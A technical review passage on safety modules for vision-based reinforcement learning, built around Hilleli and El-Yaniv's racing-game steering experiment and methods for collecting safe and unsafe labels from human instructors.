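# Safety modules for vision-based reinforcement learning: training a network to veto unsafe behaviour from an instructor's demonstrations

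## What a safety module is, and the machine learning it rests on

A safety module is an add-on for a machine that learns by trial and error. It combines a neural network that recognises dangerous situations, here from camera images, with a second controller that takes over when the network detects one. Engineers use such modules in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Some of the mistakes the system makes while learning can break the machine or hurt someone, and the module is meant to prevent those.

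Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, trained a car in a racing game to steer using only pictures of the game's screen. At each moment it could steer left, steer right or take no action. A steering network that starts from random numbers steers more or less at random. In the earliest stage of such a run, the car had about 117 accidents per 15,000 frames, or roughly 25 minutes of driving at the experiment's pace.

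### Learning by trial and error

The system that learns the task is the agent. Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its picture of the situation before choosing again. For the car, the action is a steering command and the environment is the game. The policy is the rule that turns the agent's picture of the situation into an action. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, for instance close to 1 in the correct lane and close to −1 anywhere else.

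The state is the full situation, including position, heading, speed and whatever lies beyond the next bend. An agent that learns from images never receives all of this. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play video games from the screen. They noted that a single screen is not enough to understand what is going on, so they supplied the last four frames together. Similarly, a still picture of a car near the edge of the road doesn't show whether the car is drifting off or coming back, so the steering car received two images taken half a second apart. Papers in this field usually call such a stack of images the "state", although strictly it is an observation and leaves out any hazard outside the picture.

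The immediate reward is a poor guide to steering, because turning the wheel now may put the car into a barrier two seconds later. Many methods therefore learn an action value, or Q-value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Hilleli and El-Yaniv set γ to 0.9. With that setting and about ten decisions a second, a crash one second away counts for roughly a third of its full weight, and a crash five seconds away for about half of one per cent.

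The network learns Q-values by comparing its predictions with one another. After each step, the agent has received a reward r and reached a new state s′, so the Q-value of the action it took should equal r plus γ times the highest Q-value in s′. Training moves the estimate towards that sum. Once the estimates are good, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

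An agent that always took the action it currently rated highest would rarely discover a better one. Agents therefore commonly use ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with probability ε. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, so that play was purely random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. The steering car used an ε of 0.05 throughout, so one command in twenty was random, or about one every two seconds.

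The agent also stores past steps (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it instead of on the latest step alone. Mnih and colleagues gave several reasons for this. Each step can be used in many updates. Consecutive frames are so similar that learning from them in order is inefficient. The current policy also determines which data the agent collects next, so a car that favours left turns collects mostly pictures of the left-hand side and can get stuck with a poor policy. Sampling from a longer period reduces this imbalance. The steering car's memory held only the latest 5,000 frames, about eight minutes, so any crash older than that was no longer in it.

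These methods give the agent no advance knowledge of danger. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for model-free agents, which do not learn to predict what their actions will lead to. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Training in a simulator lets the agent make these mistakes harmlessly, but only if a faithful simulator exists.

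### Learning from an instructor

Supervised learning trains a network on examples labelled with the right answer. A person might label a set of images, and training then adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, ideally also on images it has never seen. Each label comes with its example, whereas a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Supervised learning works well for recognising danger, because a person can see at a glance that the car is leaving the road and can teach the network this without a crash.

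Imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour. An instructor drives, a program records each image together with the key the instructor pressed, and a network learns to predict the key from the image. *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2018), the conference version of their work, describes two weaknesses of this approach. The instructor's skill limits how well the network can drive. Small errors also compound. A slightly late turn puts the car a little off the instructor's line, where the network has fewer examples, so its next error is larger. Eventually the car reaches a position that no demonstration covered, and its behaviour there is arbitrary.

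This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. It matters more than usual here because Hilleli and El-Yaniv used the imitation policy as the emergency controller, so it takes over just when the car has left its ordinary line.

The alarm is a classifier, a network that labels each case "safe" or "unsafe". Its error is a missed danger if it labels an unsafe case safe, and a false alarm if it labels a safe case unsafe. A missed danger is worse because it may end in a crash, while a false alarm takes a little driving time from the agent, along with whatever it would have learned in that time. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two errors. If one frame in a hundred is unsafe, a network that labels every frame safe is 99% accurate but detects no danger.

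Most classifiers produce a graded score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Saunders and colleagues wanted almost no missed dangers, so they chose a threshold that blocked readily and accepted the false alarms. They suggest starting with a very strict threshold and relaxing it until the agent can learn the task.

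### The switching rule

In a safety module, the classifier is the safety network and the emergency controller is the fallback policy (Hilleli and El-Yaniv call it the safe policy). Their safety network S takes the images s and returns a number between −1 for the riskiest state and 1 for the safest. With a threshold τ chosen beforehand, the rule is:

- if S(s) < τ, the fallback policy acts;
- otherwise, the agent acts.

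The program applies the rule at every decision. Suppose τ is 0 and the car drifts towards the grass while the scores for three successive images are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2. The fallback policy takes control on the third image and keeps it until the score returns to zero or above, a period called a takeover. The fallback policy doesn't have to be a skilled driver, or even a learned one. For a physical machine, Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggest a fixed sequence of actions that stops the car and then hands control to a human.

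Papers differ in whether a higher score means safer or more dangerous. Here S measures safety, so raising τ makes the module more cautious, whereas the network of Saunders and colleagues measures danger, so lowering its threshold has that effect. Much of the recent literature calls the module a "safety filter", which *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines as something that supervises the task policy and changes its proposed action only when necessary to avoid a catastrophic failure.

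### Judging states, judging actions, and penalties

That definition includes a proposed action, but the switching rule above does not. If a car is half on the grass and the agent has already chosen to steer back, a module that assesses only the state takes over anyway, because the agent's choice is not among its inputs. If the car is in a good position beside a barrier and random exploration produces a turn towards the barrier, the same module lets the command through and reacts only once a later image looks bad. At 50 km/h, the speed in the steering experiment, the car covers about 1.4 metres between decisions, so it often has room to recover, but a robot hand next to a wine glass may not.

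A module that judges actions receives both the state and the proposed action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) define a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 when a check has verified the action as safe and 0 otherwise. If φ(s, a) = 1, the machine executes the agent's action; if not, the module vetoes it and the machine executes a replacement. The replacement may come from a fallback controller, or it may be the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. In the benchmarks of Krasowski and colleagues, plain replacement did best on average. Their survey covers methods that prove safety from a model of the machine. A network trained on labelled pictures offers no such proof, but it can follow the same rule. Saunders and colleagues trained their network to take a game image and a proposed action and to block or allow the action.

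A network needs more information to judge actions than to judge states. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a value attached to a state cannot rank candidate actions unless the system also knows where each action leads. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests two solutions using camera images. The first scores the proposed action directly with a safety Q-value, which estimates how well the machine will avoid failure instead of how much reward it will collect. The second uses a world model (a learned model that predicts what the machine will observe after an action) to forecast the next state, and the module scores that forecast. In both, a safe policy takes over when the score is too low. Scoring the forecast was likely the better choice where the underlying vision model supported a good world model,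 and the direct score was preferable elsewhere.

A penalty leaves the controls alone and changes the reward. Let h(s) measure how badly a state violates the safety requirement, with positive values for violations. The agent then receives

r − β · max(h(s), 0)

in place of r, where β sets the size of the penalty. The car still hits the barrier. It collects a low reward for doing so and, if training goes well, hits the barrier less often afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe the difficulty with β: a small value can permit violations, and a large one can make the policy overcautious. Ending the practice run at each crash, another common device, has the same limitation, since, as Wu and colleagues note, it does nothing to stop the policy from reaching the crash.

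Even a very large penalty may not stop an agent from causing catastrophes. In two of their three Atari games, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty well above anything the agent could earn in a game, and the agents still caused catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. The agent periodically had to cause the catastrophe again to relearn how bad it was.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared penalties with safety filtering on a simulated drone. Under standard training, 82.8% of steps violated a constraint. The most effective penalty reduced this to 67.0%, while training with a safety filter, starting from safe positions and penalising each correction reduced it to 0.22%. The filter used an accurate model of the drone's motion rather than camera images, so we shouldn't expect as large a gap from a module learned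 from images.

That penalty for corrections shows that a veto and a penalty can work together. It depends on the distance between the action the agent proposed and the one the filter executed, so the agent is penalised for a bad proposal before it causes any harm. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention by the safety check improved training. Hilleli and El-Yaniv considered building safety into the reward, with extremely low values for unsafe states. They kept a separate network because their instructor labelled in real time and could give yes-or-no answers more easily than grades.

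### Fewer accidents and faster learning

Hilleli and El-Yaniv claim that, with their module, the agent trained "faster and with fewer accidents". It is clear why the module would reduce accidents. The argument for speed is that an agent exploring at random spends much of its time in places a good driver would never visit, and the module cuts those visits short. This is plausible, but a module can reduce accidents without speeding up training.

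In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car on two tasks with a filter that checks each proposed action by simulating what would follow. The car had no safety violations in either task. The filter sped up learning substantially when the car earned reward for circling at speed inside a walled square, where pursuing reward also risks hitting the wall. The gain was smaller when the car had to drive to a goal, because the shortest route often avoided the obstacles anyway. Oh and colleagues also proved that a perfect filter, one that stops every unsafe action and no safe one, does not lower the performance the agent can eventually reach. The proof doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, which they left to future work.

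Whether training is faster also depends on whether one counts interactions or computing time. The filtered drone of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues passed a set level of performance with 2.5 times fewer interactions, but each training step took about five times as long, so total computing time roughly doubled. In a slower, more realistic simulation, the difference per step shrank to 13%. On a real machine, where every interaction takes flying or driving time, the number of interactions probably matters more. Results also vary for shields, which are filters computed from a simplified model of the environment. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), shielded training usually needed about as many practice runs as unshielded training, but much more time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), shields sped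 up learning overall but barely helped in one task, where the shield often did not restrict the agent at all.

Good task performance is not evidence that an agent is safe. One of the agents in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. When trained without a shield, it settled at a reasonable reward but violated the safety requirement throughout training.

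## The original experiment: a car learning to steer in a racing game

Hilleli and El-Yaniv ran their experiment in Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing game that they considered among the most realistic of its time. They had no access to the game's internals, so the learning program had only the picture on the screen, without the measurements an open simulator can provide, such as the car's distance from the roadside or its angle to the road. The program also had to practise in real time, whereas they estimated that learning an Atari game in an open emulator can be 100 times faster. They wanted to show that reinforcement learning can work under these limits, since many real-world tasks impose them too.

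The car only had to steer, because a simple hand-written controller read the speed from the screen and held it at 50 km/h. There was no other traffic. At each decision the networks received two colour screenshots, shrunk from 1024 × 768 pixels to 192 × 144, for a total of about 166,000 numbers. Hilleli and El-Yaniv blanked out the speedometer in these images so the networks could not rely on it.

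Capturing the image, running the networks and updating them took 70 milliseconds on average, and the previous key stayed pressed until the new command arrived. At 50 km/h, the car therefore travelled about a metre before each command took effect, including commands from the fallback policy. The 2016 version of the work gives the delay as 7 milliseconds in an otherwise almost identical passage, so one of the two figures may be an error.

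### Learning to drive from demonstrations

In the first stage, imitation, a person played the game from the keyboard for about two hours on the tracks Black Cat County, Imola and Nürburgring. A program saved the screen and the pressed key ten times a second, giving about 70,000 samples. The driver went as fast as possible, tried to avoid accidents and ignored the lane markings, which only Black Cat County has.

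The policy network has four convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and two fully connected layers, which combine the patterns into a decision. (The full specification is in the conference paper's supplement.) Its three outputs are the probabilities of steering left, steering right and taking no action. Training minimised the average of

−log P(a | s)

over all samples, where P(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the key the driver actually pressed. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh most.

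Hilleli and El-Yaniv wanted only basic competence from this stage: a car that could get around without doing much damage. They also used the result as the starting point for both the reward network and the agent, and as the fallback policy. The demonstrator raced, while the agent later drove at a fixed 50 km/h, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not say whether the speed control was already on during the demonstrations. If it was off, the fallback policy learned to steer from images of a faster car.

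### A reward for one lane

The agent had to stay in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road, a harder task than the demonstrator's. Hilleli and El-Yaniv could not compute a reward from the car's position without access to the game's internals, so they trained a network to supply one. An instructor labelled about 30,000 frames, roughly an hour of driving, with +1 if the car was in the target lane and −1 otherwise. Recognising the lane is easier than staying in it, so the instructor could teach the agent to drive better than they themselves could.

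The reward network R has the same layers as the policy network and started from its trained weights. But it has a single output, which a tanh function limits to the range −1 to 1. Training minimised the squared difference between the label l and the output, (l − R(s))². Hilleli and El-Yaniv kept a fifth of the recordings out of training for validation, and the network reached 97% accuracy on those frames.

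That figure probably makes the network look slightly better than it was. They kept the version that did best on the validation frames, so those frames were not a fully independent test. They also do not say how they divided the recordings. Frames a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, so if they drew the validation frames at random, nearly every one had a near-duplicate in the training data.

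They also trained the reward network on only a fifth of the labelled frames, or about ten minutes of driving. Its accuracy dropped to 66%, and an agent trained on its reward performed worse.

The lane reward contains almost no information about danger. A car cruising in the wrong lane and a car wedged against a barrier both get −1. A crash therefore reduces the agent's total reward only through the time it spends out of its lane, and an agent already in the wrong lane loses nothing on impact. The safety network adds the missing distinction between safe and unsafe behaviour.

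### The safety network and its fallback

To get examples for the safety network, an instructor drove the car and deliberately alternated between safe driving and driving on the edge of the road or beyond it. Frames with the car on the road and facing the right way got the label +1, and all others got −1. The safety network has the same layers as the lane-reward network, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained it in the same way, but on these frames.

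These labels describe the car's current position and give little information about where it will be in a second. A car in the middle of the road that is starting to veer towards the barrier is still labelled safe. A car driving along the edge is labelled unsafe before it hits anything, which gives the module some warning. The network could in principle learn to detect a drift from its two screenshots, but the labels train it to do so only when the car is already at the edge.

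The 2016 version used the same labelling rule for a different purpose. The agent's first, simpler task was to stay on the road in any lane, and its reward network learned from labels of +1 for "on the road, facing the right way" and −1 for everything else. To save the instructor work, Hilleli and El-Yaniv reused the demonstration recordings as the +1 examples. They found this yes-or-no judgement considerably easier to learn than steering, so it may be possible to train a network to recognise unsafe driving before training one to drive well.

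El-Yaniv and Hilleli's 2022 patent, *Method and Device for a Computerized Mechanical Device*, describes another way to collect the labels, in which the instructor scores states while the machine performs the task under the imitation policy. The network then learns from situations that policy actually gets into, rather than those a person thinks of staging. The steering experiment used staged edge driving, so its results don't show how well the patent's variant works.

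When the safety score fell below the threshold, the imitation policy took over the steering. It was already trained, and its demonstrator had been trying to avoid accidents. Hilleli and El-Yaniv call this choice specific to their application and doubt that it is the best one in general. One weakness is that the fallback policy learned only from the ordinary demonstrations, although the staged footage must have included the instructor steering back onto the road, which is what a fallback policy has to do. The speed was also fixed at 50 km/h, so the policy could steer in an emergency but not brake.

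The safety network evaluates only the picture and never receives a proposed action. *Ignition* (2018), a paper on training self-driving cars in the same game, describes the network somewhat inaccurately as limiting the actions available to the agent.

### Four days of practice

For the last stage, Hilleli and El-Yaniv used double deep Q-learning, a variant of the Q-learning described in the previous section. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the highest Q-value in the next state, and if the estimates are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high. Suppose all three steering commands are really worth 5, and the network puts them at 4.6, 5.1 and 5.7. The training target then uses 5.7, and the error spreads to earlier states. The double version splits the work between two sets of network weights:

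target = r + γ · Q_old(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a)

The current network, Q, picks the action, and an older copy, Q_old, estimates its value. For example, Q_old might value the third command at 4.9. The two copies are less likely to overestimate the same action, so the estimates stay closer to the true values.

The agent's Q-network has the same layers as the policy network, except for the final step that turns outputs into probabilities. To start the agent from the imitation policy, Hilleli and El-Yaniv copied every layer except the last, which they filled with random values. An agent with a random last layer would steer badly whatever its other layers had learned, so they first let the imitation policy drive and trained only the last two layers of the Q-network to estimate how much reward that driving would bring. The agent then took over the driving, and training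 could change the whole network.

The car practised on Black Cat County for 3.5 million frames, or about four days. The program restarted the game whenever the car stood still, for instance against an obstacle, or drove the wrong way. It detected both cases with simple image processing.

### Accidents during training

Hilleli and El-Yaniv counted accidents by reading the speed from successive frames and recording an accident whenever it changed by more than a set amount. This method should catch a collision with a barrier, but it could miss a gentle slide onto the grass, and it might record two accidents when a car bounces from one wall to the other.

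The experiment compared an agent that started from random weights, one that started from weights learned by imitation, and one that started from the imitation weights and also had the safety module. The paper gives the average number of accidents per epoch for four periods of training. An epoch is 15,000 frames, or about 25 minutes. The totals come from multiplying each average by the number of epochs in its period.

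| | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41.0 | about 6,460 |
| Imitation start | 67.0 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | about 6,230 |
| Imitation start and module | 47.0 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 | about 3,420 |

The module cut accidents by about 2,800, or 45%, compared with the imitation start alone. The car still had about 3,420 accidents in 50 hours, more than one a minute, and on a real road a single accident could have ended the experiment.

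On its own, the imitation start, which used two hours of demonstrations, seems to have reduced accidents only for the first few hours of driving. In the first three epochs it had 43% fewer accidents than the random start, but its accident rate barely changed for the first 39 epochs, about 16 hours of driving, while the random start caught up. The two were level between epochs 12 and 39, and after that the random start did slightly better. Over the whole period the imitation start prevented about 230 accidents, less than 4%.

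Compared with the imitation start alone, the module cut accidents by about 30% in the first 12 epochs and by 47% to 48% afterwards. Only about 230 of the 2,800 avoided accidents fall in the first 12 epochs, so Hilleli and El-Yaniv's statement that the reduction came "mostly in the initial stage of the RL" is wrong for this comparison. It is fair for the comparison with the random start, where the reduction shrank from 60% in the first three epochs to 43% in the last period.

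When the car has an accident with the module running, the safety network may have missed the danger or raised the alarm too late to save the car, or the fallback policy may have had room to recover and steered into the wall anyway. Hilleli and El-Yaniv don't separate these cases, so readers can't tell from the table which half of the module to improve first. They also give no accident rate for the imitation policy driving alone. That rate would be useful because a fallback policy that crashes often under ordinary conditions is unlikely to do better in an emergency.

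The last period spans 81 epochs, so its averages obscure some late progress. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report that in the final epochs, the agents with the imitation start could complete tracks without accidents, both with and without the module. This supports the method as a whole but weakens their claim that the experiment shows all the components are essential. The module made training less destructive but was not needed for the end result.

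### Reward and takeovers

The imitation policy earned an average lane reward of −0.45. If nearly all the reward network's outputs were close to +1 or −1, this means the car was in the designated lane a little over a quarter of the time, about as expected from a driver who ignores the markings on a four-lane road. The trained agent earned more, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv admit that the comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody had asked the demonstrator to keep to a lane.

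The agent with the module earned a higher average reward throughout training than the agent with the imitation start alone. Its average Q-values were also higher, but these are weaker evidence because they are the agent's own predictions. Hilleli and El-Yaniv take the gap between the reward curves as proof of faster learning, but some of it could arise without any learning. A car that has crashed may sit against a barrier at −1 per frame until the game restarts, so a module that prevents crashes raises the average reward even if the agent keeps to its lane no better than before. Takeovers may lower the average, because the fallback policy doesn't aim for the lane.

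One could settle this by switching the safety module off from time to time and measuring how the agent drives alone, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv report no such test. The reward curves and the accident table therefore both measure the combined performance of the agent and the module.

The best evidence that the agent itself improved is the fall in the takeover rate during training. This rate is the share of frames in which the safety network gave an unsafe score and the fallback policy drove. Hilleli and El-Yaniv interpret the fall as a sign that the agent became less likely to get into danger, which is the more natural reading. The rate could also have fallen because the agent was getting into dangerous situations that the safety network failed to recognise, but then accidents should have risen, and they fell from 47.0 to 23.3 per epoch.

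Hilleli and El-Yaniv also compared agents that started from random weights, and the agent with the module again earned more reward than the one without it. The module's benefit therefore doesn't depend on giving the agent a head start. The agent with the module still relied on the demonstrations, because its fallback policy had learned from them. They don't report how many accidents this agent had. The imitation start's advantage faded quickly, so a random start with the module might have led to about as few accidents as the full combination. In that case, a builder could skip copying weights into the agent.

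### Gaps in the reporting

The module's fallback policy learned from demonstrations on three tracks, including Black Cat County, where the agent then practised. Hilleli and El-Yaniv list these tracks as the source of data for the policy and reward networks. They don't say where they recorded the footage for the safety network, but it was probably on the same tracks. The accident table therefore shows how the module performed on a track used to train at least part of it, and the result on a new track could be worse.

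Some indirect evidence suggests that a network of this kind can cope with a new track. In the 2016 version, the agent practised its simpler task on a fourth track, Mugello, which had supplied no training data. Its reward came from the network that judged whether the car was on the road and facing the right way, the same judgement the safety network makes. The agent learned to earn more of that reward, but the score came from the network under test, so any systematic mistakes it made on Mugello would have gone unnoticed. Later work on the same game suggests that driving skill can also transfer. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing* (2024), which built a test platform on Assetto Corsa, found that demonstrations from other tracks helped agents adapt quickly to new ones, with fewer safety hazards.

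In the main text of both versions, Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not give the safety network's number of labelled frames, the share that were unsafe, its accuracy, or its rates of missed dangers and false alarms. They write that training continued until "a statistical test" showed accurate results on test data, but they do not name the test or the level it required. The amount of data matters because, in the lane reward experiment, a network of the same design fell from 97% to 66% accuracy when trained on only a fifth of the examples. Without the frame count, someone who wants to copy the safety network can't tell whether to plan for ten minutes of edge driving or several hours.

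Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not report the threshold either, saying only that they fixed it in advance. The claims in their patent refer to "an identified threshold safety value" without giving a number. Zero would be a natural choice, since the score runs from −1 to 1 and the labels sit at the two ends. A stricter threshold would have meant more takeovers and perhaps fewer accidents, so the 45% applies only to the unknown threshold they used, and the published results do not show whether another would have done much better.

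Hilleli and El-Yaniv also do not say what the replay memory recorded during takeovers, so it is unclear what the agent learned from them. During a takeover, the agent might choose to steer left while the fallback policy steers right and saves the car. If the memory recorded the executed command, the agent could learn from the rescue, but if it recorded the agent's own choice, the agent would learn that steering left had worked. The program could also have left these frames out of the memory. What the memory recorded could affect both the speed of learning and the number of accidents.

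The accident table stops at epoch 120, after 1.8 million frames, while training ran for 3.5 million. The remark about clean laps suggests that accidents became rarer, but there are no counts for the second half of training, so it is unclear whether the module still made a difference by then or whether the two agents had converged.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the result would hold up if the experiment were repeated. Hilleli and El-Yaniv give neither the number of runs behind each result nor any measure of spread, and at four days per run they may have done each one only once. A gap of 2,800 accidents is too large to be explained by chance in the counting, but reinforcement learning can produce quite different drivers from the same program, depending on its initial random numbers and early mistakes. A single pair of runs cannot separate this luck from the effect of the module. The lead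 in all four periods doesn't help much, because an agent that gets off to a lucky start may keep its advantage through the whole run. For the same reason, the small differences in the table deserve little weight, including the random start's slight lead over the imitation start after epoch 39.

The experiment should be easier to repeat now. *Vision-Based Autonomous Driving with Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning in a High-Fidelity Simulator* (Ortiz Velásquez, 2025) presents a framework for training and evaluating camera-based driving agents in Assetto Corsa. The framework supports real-time interaction and has a distributed learning system designed to collect data efficiently. With such tools, a researcher could run each condition several times, add the missing accident count for a random start with the module, and test every agent with its module switched off.

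## Collecting examples of safe and unsafe behaviour from an instructor

The labels used to train a safety network largely define what it treats as a hazard. For the steering car, the instructor provided unsafe examples by driving badly on purpose. An instructor can also block an agent's dangerous actions, stop a run that turns unsafe, take over the controls, or demonstrate only safe behaviour and let a program infer what is unsafe. Each method produces yes-or-no labels, but "unsafe" may mean off the road, about to crash, uncomfortably close to something, or merely different from what the instructor would have done. The difference matters because, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a safety claim requires a clearly defined hazard.

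### Staging danger

Staging unsafe behaviour is quick because the instructor decides how many examples to record. Hilleli and El-Yaniv staged edge driving on the same three tracks they used for the demonstrations, according to a caption in the 2016 version of their paper. The data leaves out any danger the instructor didn't think of or couldn't produce.

Some situations are too dangerous to stage, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, collected examples of "near-dangerous" states, which a robot must pass through before it can reach a dangerous one. To teach a robot to cut food safely, they held their arms close to it without letting the knife touch them. If the examples cover every route to a dangerous state, a robot that avoids all near-dangerous states can't reach it.

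Their system, SECURE, uses the examples to learn a control barrier function, a score h(s) that should meet three conditions:

- h(s) ≥ 0 for the safe states;
- h(s) < 0 for the near-dangerous states;
- (h(s′) − h(s)) / Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0 whenever h(s) ≥ 0.

Here s′ is the next state, Δt is the time between the two states, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first two conditions describe a classifier with a threshold of zero, and the network learns them from the labels. The third limits how fast the score may fall. If α(h) = h and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the score may drop by at most 0.1 from a value of 1, but by at most 0.02 from a value of 0.2, so the machine has to approach the boundary more and more slowly. SECURE applies this condition when it chooses actions, so it needs a model that predicts s′.

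In a user study, twelve people taught a robot to serve coffee while they fetched a book beside it. Each guided the robot's arm through the task five times. The experimenters then replayed the motion, paused it at four points and asked the participant to show safe and unsafe positions for their own arm and safe and unsafe tilts of the cup. This took less than an hour and gave 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person.

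These labels reflect personal comfort as well as physical danger, so Yang and colleagues compared safety functions trained on one person's examples with functions trained on everyone's. One participant called a robot with the pooled function "overly safe", and another said the personal function matched their comfort zone exactly. But when the task policy had learned from everyone's demonstrations, participants rated safety almost the same, at 35.4 out of 42 with a personal function and 35.3 with the pooled one. The study was too small to show a significant difference between any of the versions.

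The clearest benefit came in simulation, where a robot arm had to push a top-heavy block. An ordinary imitation method toppled the block in 31.3% of runs, and SECURE never did. The near-dangerous examples covered three ways to knock the block over: pushing too high, too fast, or both. Staging such examples suits a task like this, where someone can list the ways to fail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impractical for real driving, where even demonstrating an undesirable state could put people at risk.

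### Blocking actions and stopping runs

An instructor who blocks actions watches the agent and stops each dangerous action before the agent carries it out. Saunders and colleagues collected their Atari labels this way. Each label applies to a state-action pair, so it can train a network that judges actions, and the examples come from mistakes the agent makes. But the task has to run slowly enough for a person to check every action. Blocked actions are also never carried out, so nobody finds out whether they would have caused harm. If an overcautious instructor labels harmless actions as dangerous, nobody can detect the mistake from the recording.

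An emergency stop requires less of the instructor, who only has to end the run when something goes wrong. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa explain in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) that a stop marks behaviour that should not continue but doesn't specify what the machine should have done instead. It also doesn't identify which earlier action caused the problem.

Frames without a stop are just as easy to misread. In one of their simulations, a program intervened whenever a lunar lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid these interventions stayed away from the ground. This matters less for a safety module, because the agent still earns its reward for landing, but a run without a stop shows only that nobody objected to it. Pronovost and colleagues also point out that an action can pass without a stop but lead to states where a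 stop is unavoidable, so a network that learns only from the stopped frames will underestimate the danger of earlier actions.

### Taking over the controls

On a real robot or car, the supervisor can often take the controls. The timing of a takeover marks behaviour the supervisor wouldn't accept, and the commands that follow show a possible way out. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the person decides when to take over and then has full control. In DAgger, an earlier imitation method, the expert had to give the right action while the learner was still driving. Kelly and colleagues argue that people do this badly because the controls seem to lag.

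Ordinary testing can produce takeover labels without extra work. *LaND* (2020) describes a mobile robot whose log recorded camera images, steering commands and whether the safety driver had switched the autonomy off. A network trained on this log predicted the probability of a future disengagement from the current image and a series of planned commands.

A takeover label shows only that a person intervened, and people intervene for reasons other than danger. In a study in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when its progress stalled, as expected under a protocol that called for intervention when the robot was failing or making too little progress. A safety network trained on such data would flag a robot as unsafe when it was only slow.

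In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule. They trained a robot arm with a 16-joint hand to pick up objects and open a drawer, using two cameras. The operator pressed a pedal to take control only when the robot was about to leave its permitted workspace, or when it had dropped the object or visibly lost its grip but could still pick it up. The operator released the pedal once the problem was over and made no corrections to tidy up the robot's movements.

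The pedal labels every step of the recording. Their system, WHIRL, trains a world model on a compressed description of the robot's observations and the action. It predicts the next description, the reward, whether the run will end, and the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step. Because the target is the next position of the pedal, the network learns to anticipate a takeover. Alongside its usual training, the agent learns to favour actions with a high value of

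r − d − 0.4p − u

where r is the predicted reward, d the predicted probability that the run ends, p the predicted probability of a takeover, and u the disagreement among five predictions of the next state. The prediction therefore acts as a penalty during training, while the human at the pedal provides the veto. A builder could put a threshold on p and use it as a safety network, but Yin and colleagues did not test this.

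With the pedal disabled, the robot succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials across five tasks, 17 to 30 percentage points more than a version that learned from takeovers without a world model. In the drawer-pulling task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3% for that version. On two tasks, another version that predicted takeovers but gave p no weight took longer to reach the point where it hardly needed the operator. The prediction itself therefore seems to help, in addition to the rest of the world model.

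Each of these results comes from a single training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. That knowledge could have affected how often the operator pressed the pedal, though it is less likely to have affected the success rates. Yin and colleagues also warn that the predictor reflects the operator's habits and level of caution, and may need recalibrating for another operator. They therefore kept p out of the reward, where these habits would have altered the agent's estimates of every action's value.

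### Showing only safe behaviour

When an instructor demonstrates only safe behaviour, the unsafe examples must come from another source. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) started with 500 runs in which a person used a mouse to guide a dot through a simple maze. The dot had to reach a target without touching the outer border or a hole in the floor. The person's moves gave 7,228 positive examples.

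A program then generated 15,994 negative examples in two ways. At each position, it tried moves of the maximum length in different directions and kept those that ended in failure. It also labelled the reverse of each of the person's moves as negative. Moves that end in failure are dangerous, but the program can only find them with a simulator or map in which crashing does no harm. A reversed move isn't dangerous, because it returns the dot to where it safely stood a moment before. The network therefore learned partly what was unsafe and partly which way the person was going. Pham and colleagues note that both shortcuts work only because the maze is so simple.

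Their network outputs limits on the action instead of a verdict. For each state it produces a matrix G and a vector b, and the permitted actions x are those that satisfy

Gx ≤ b.

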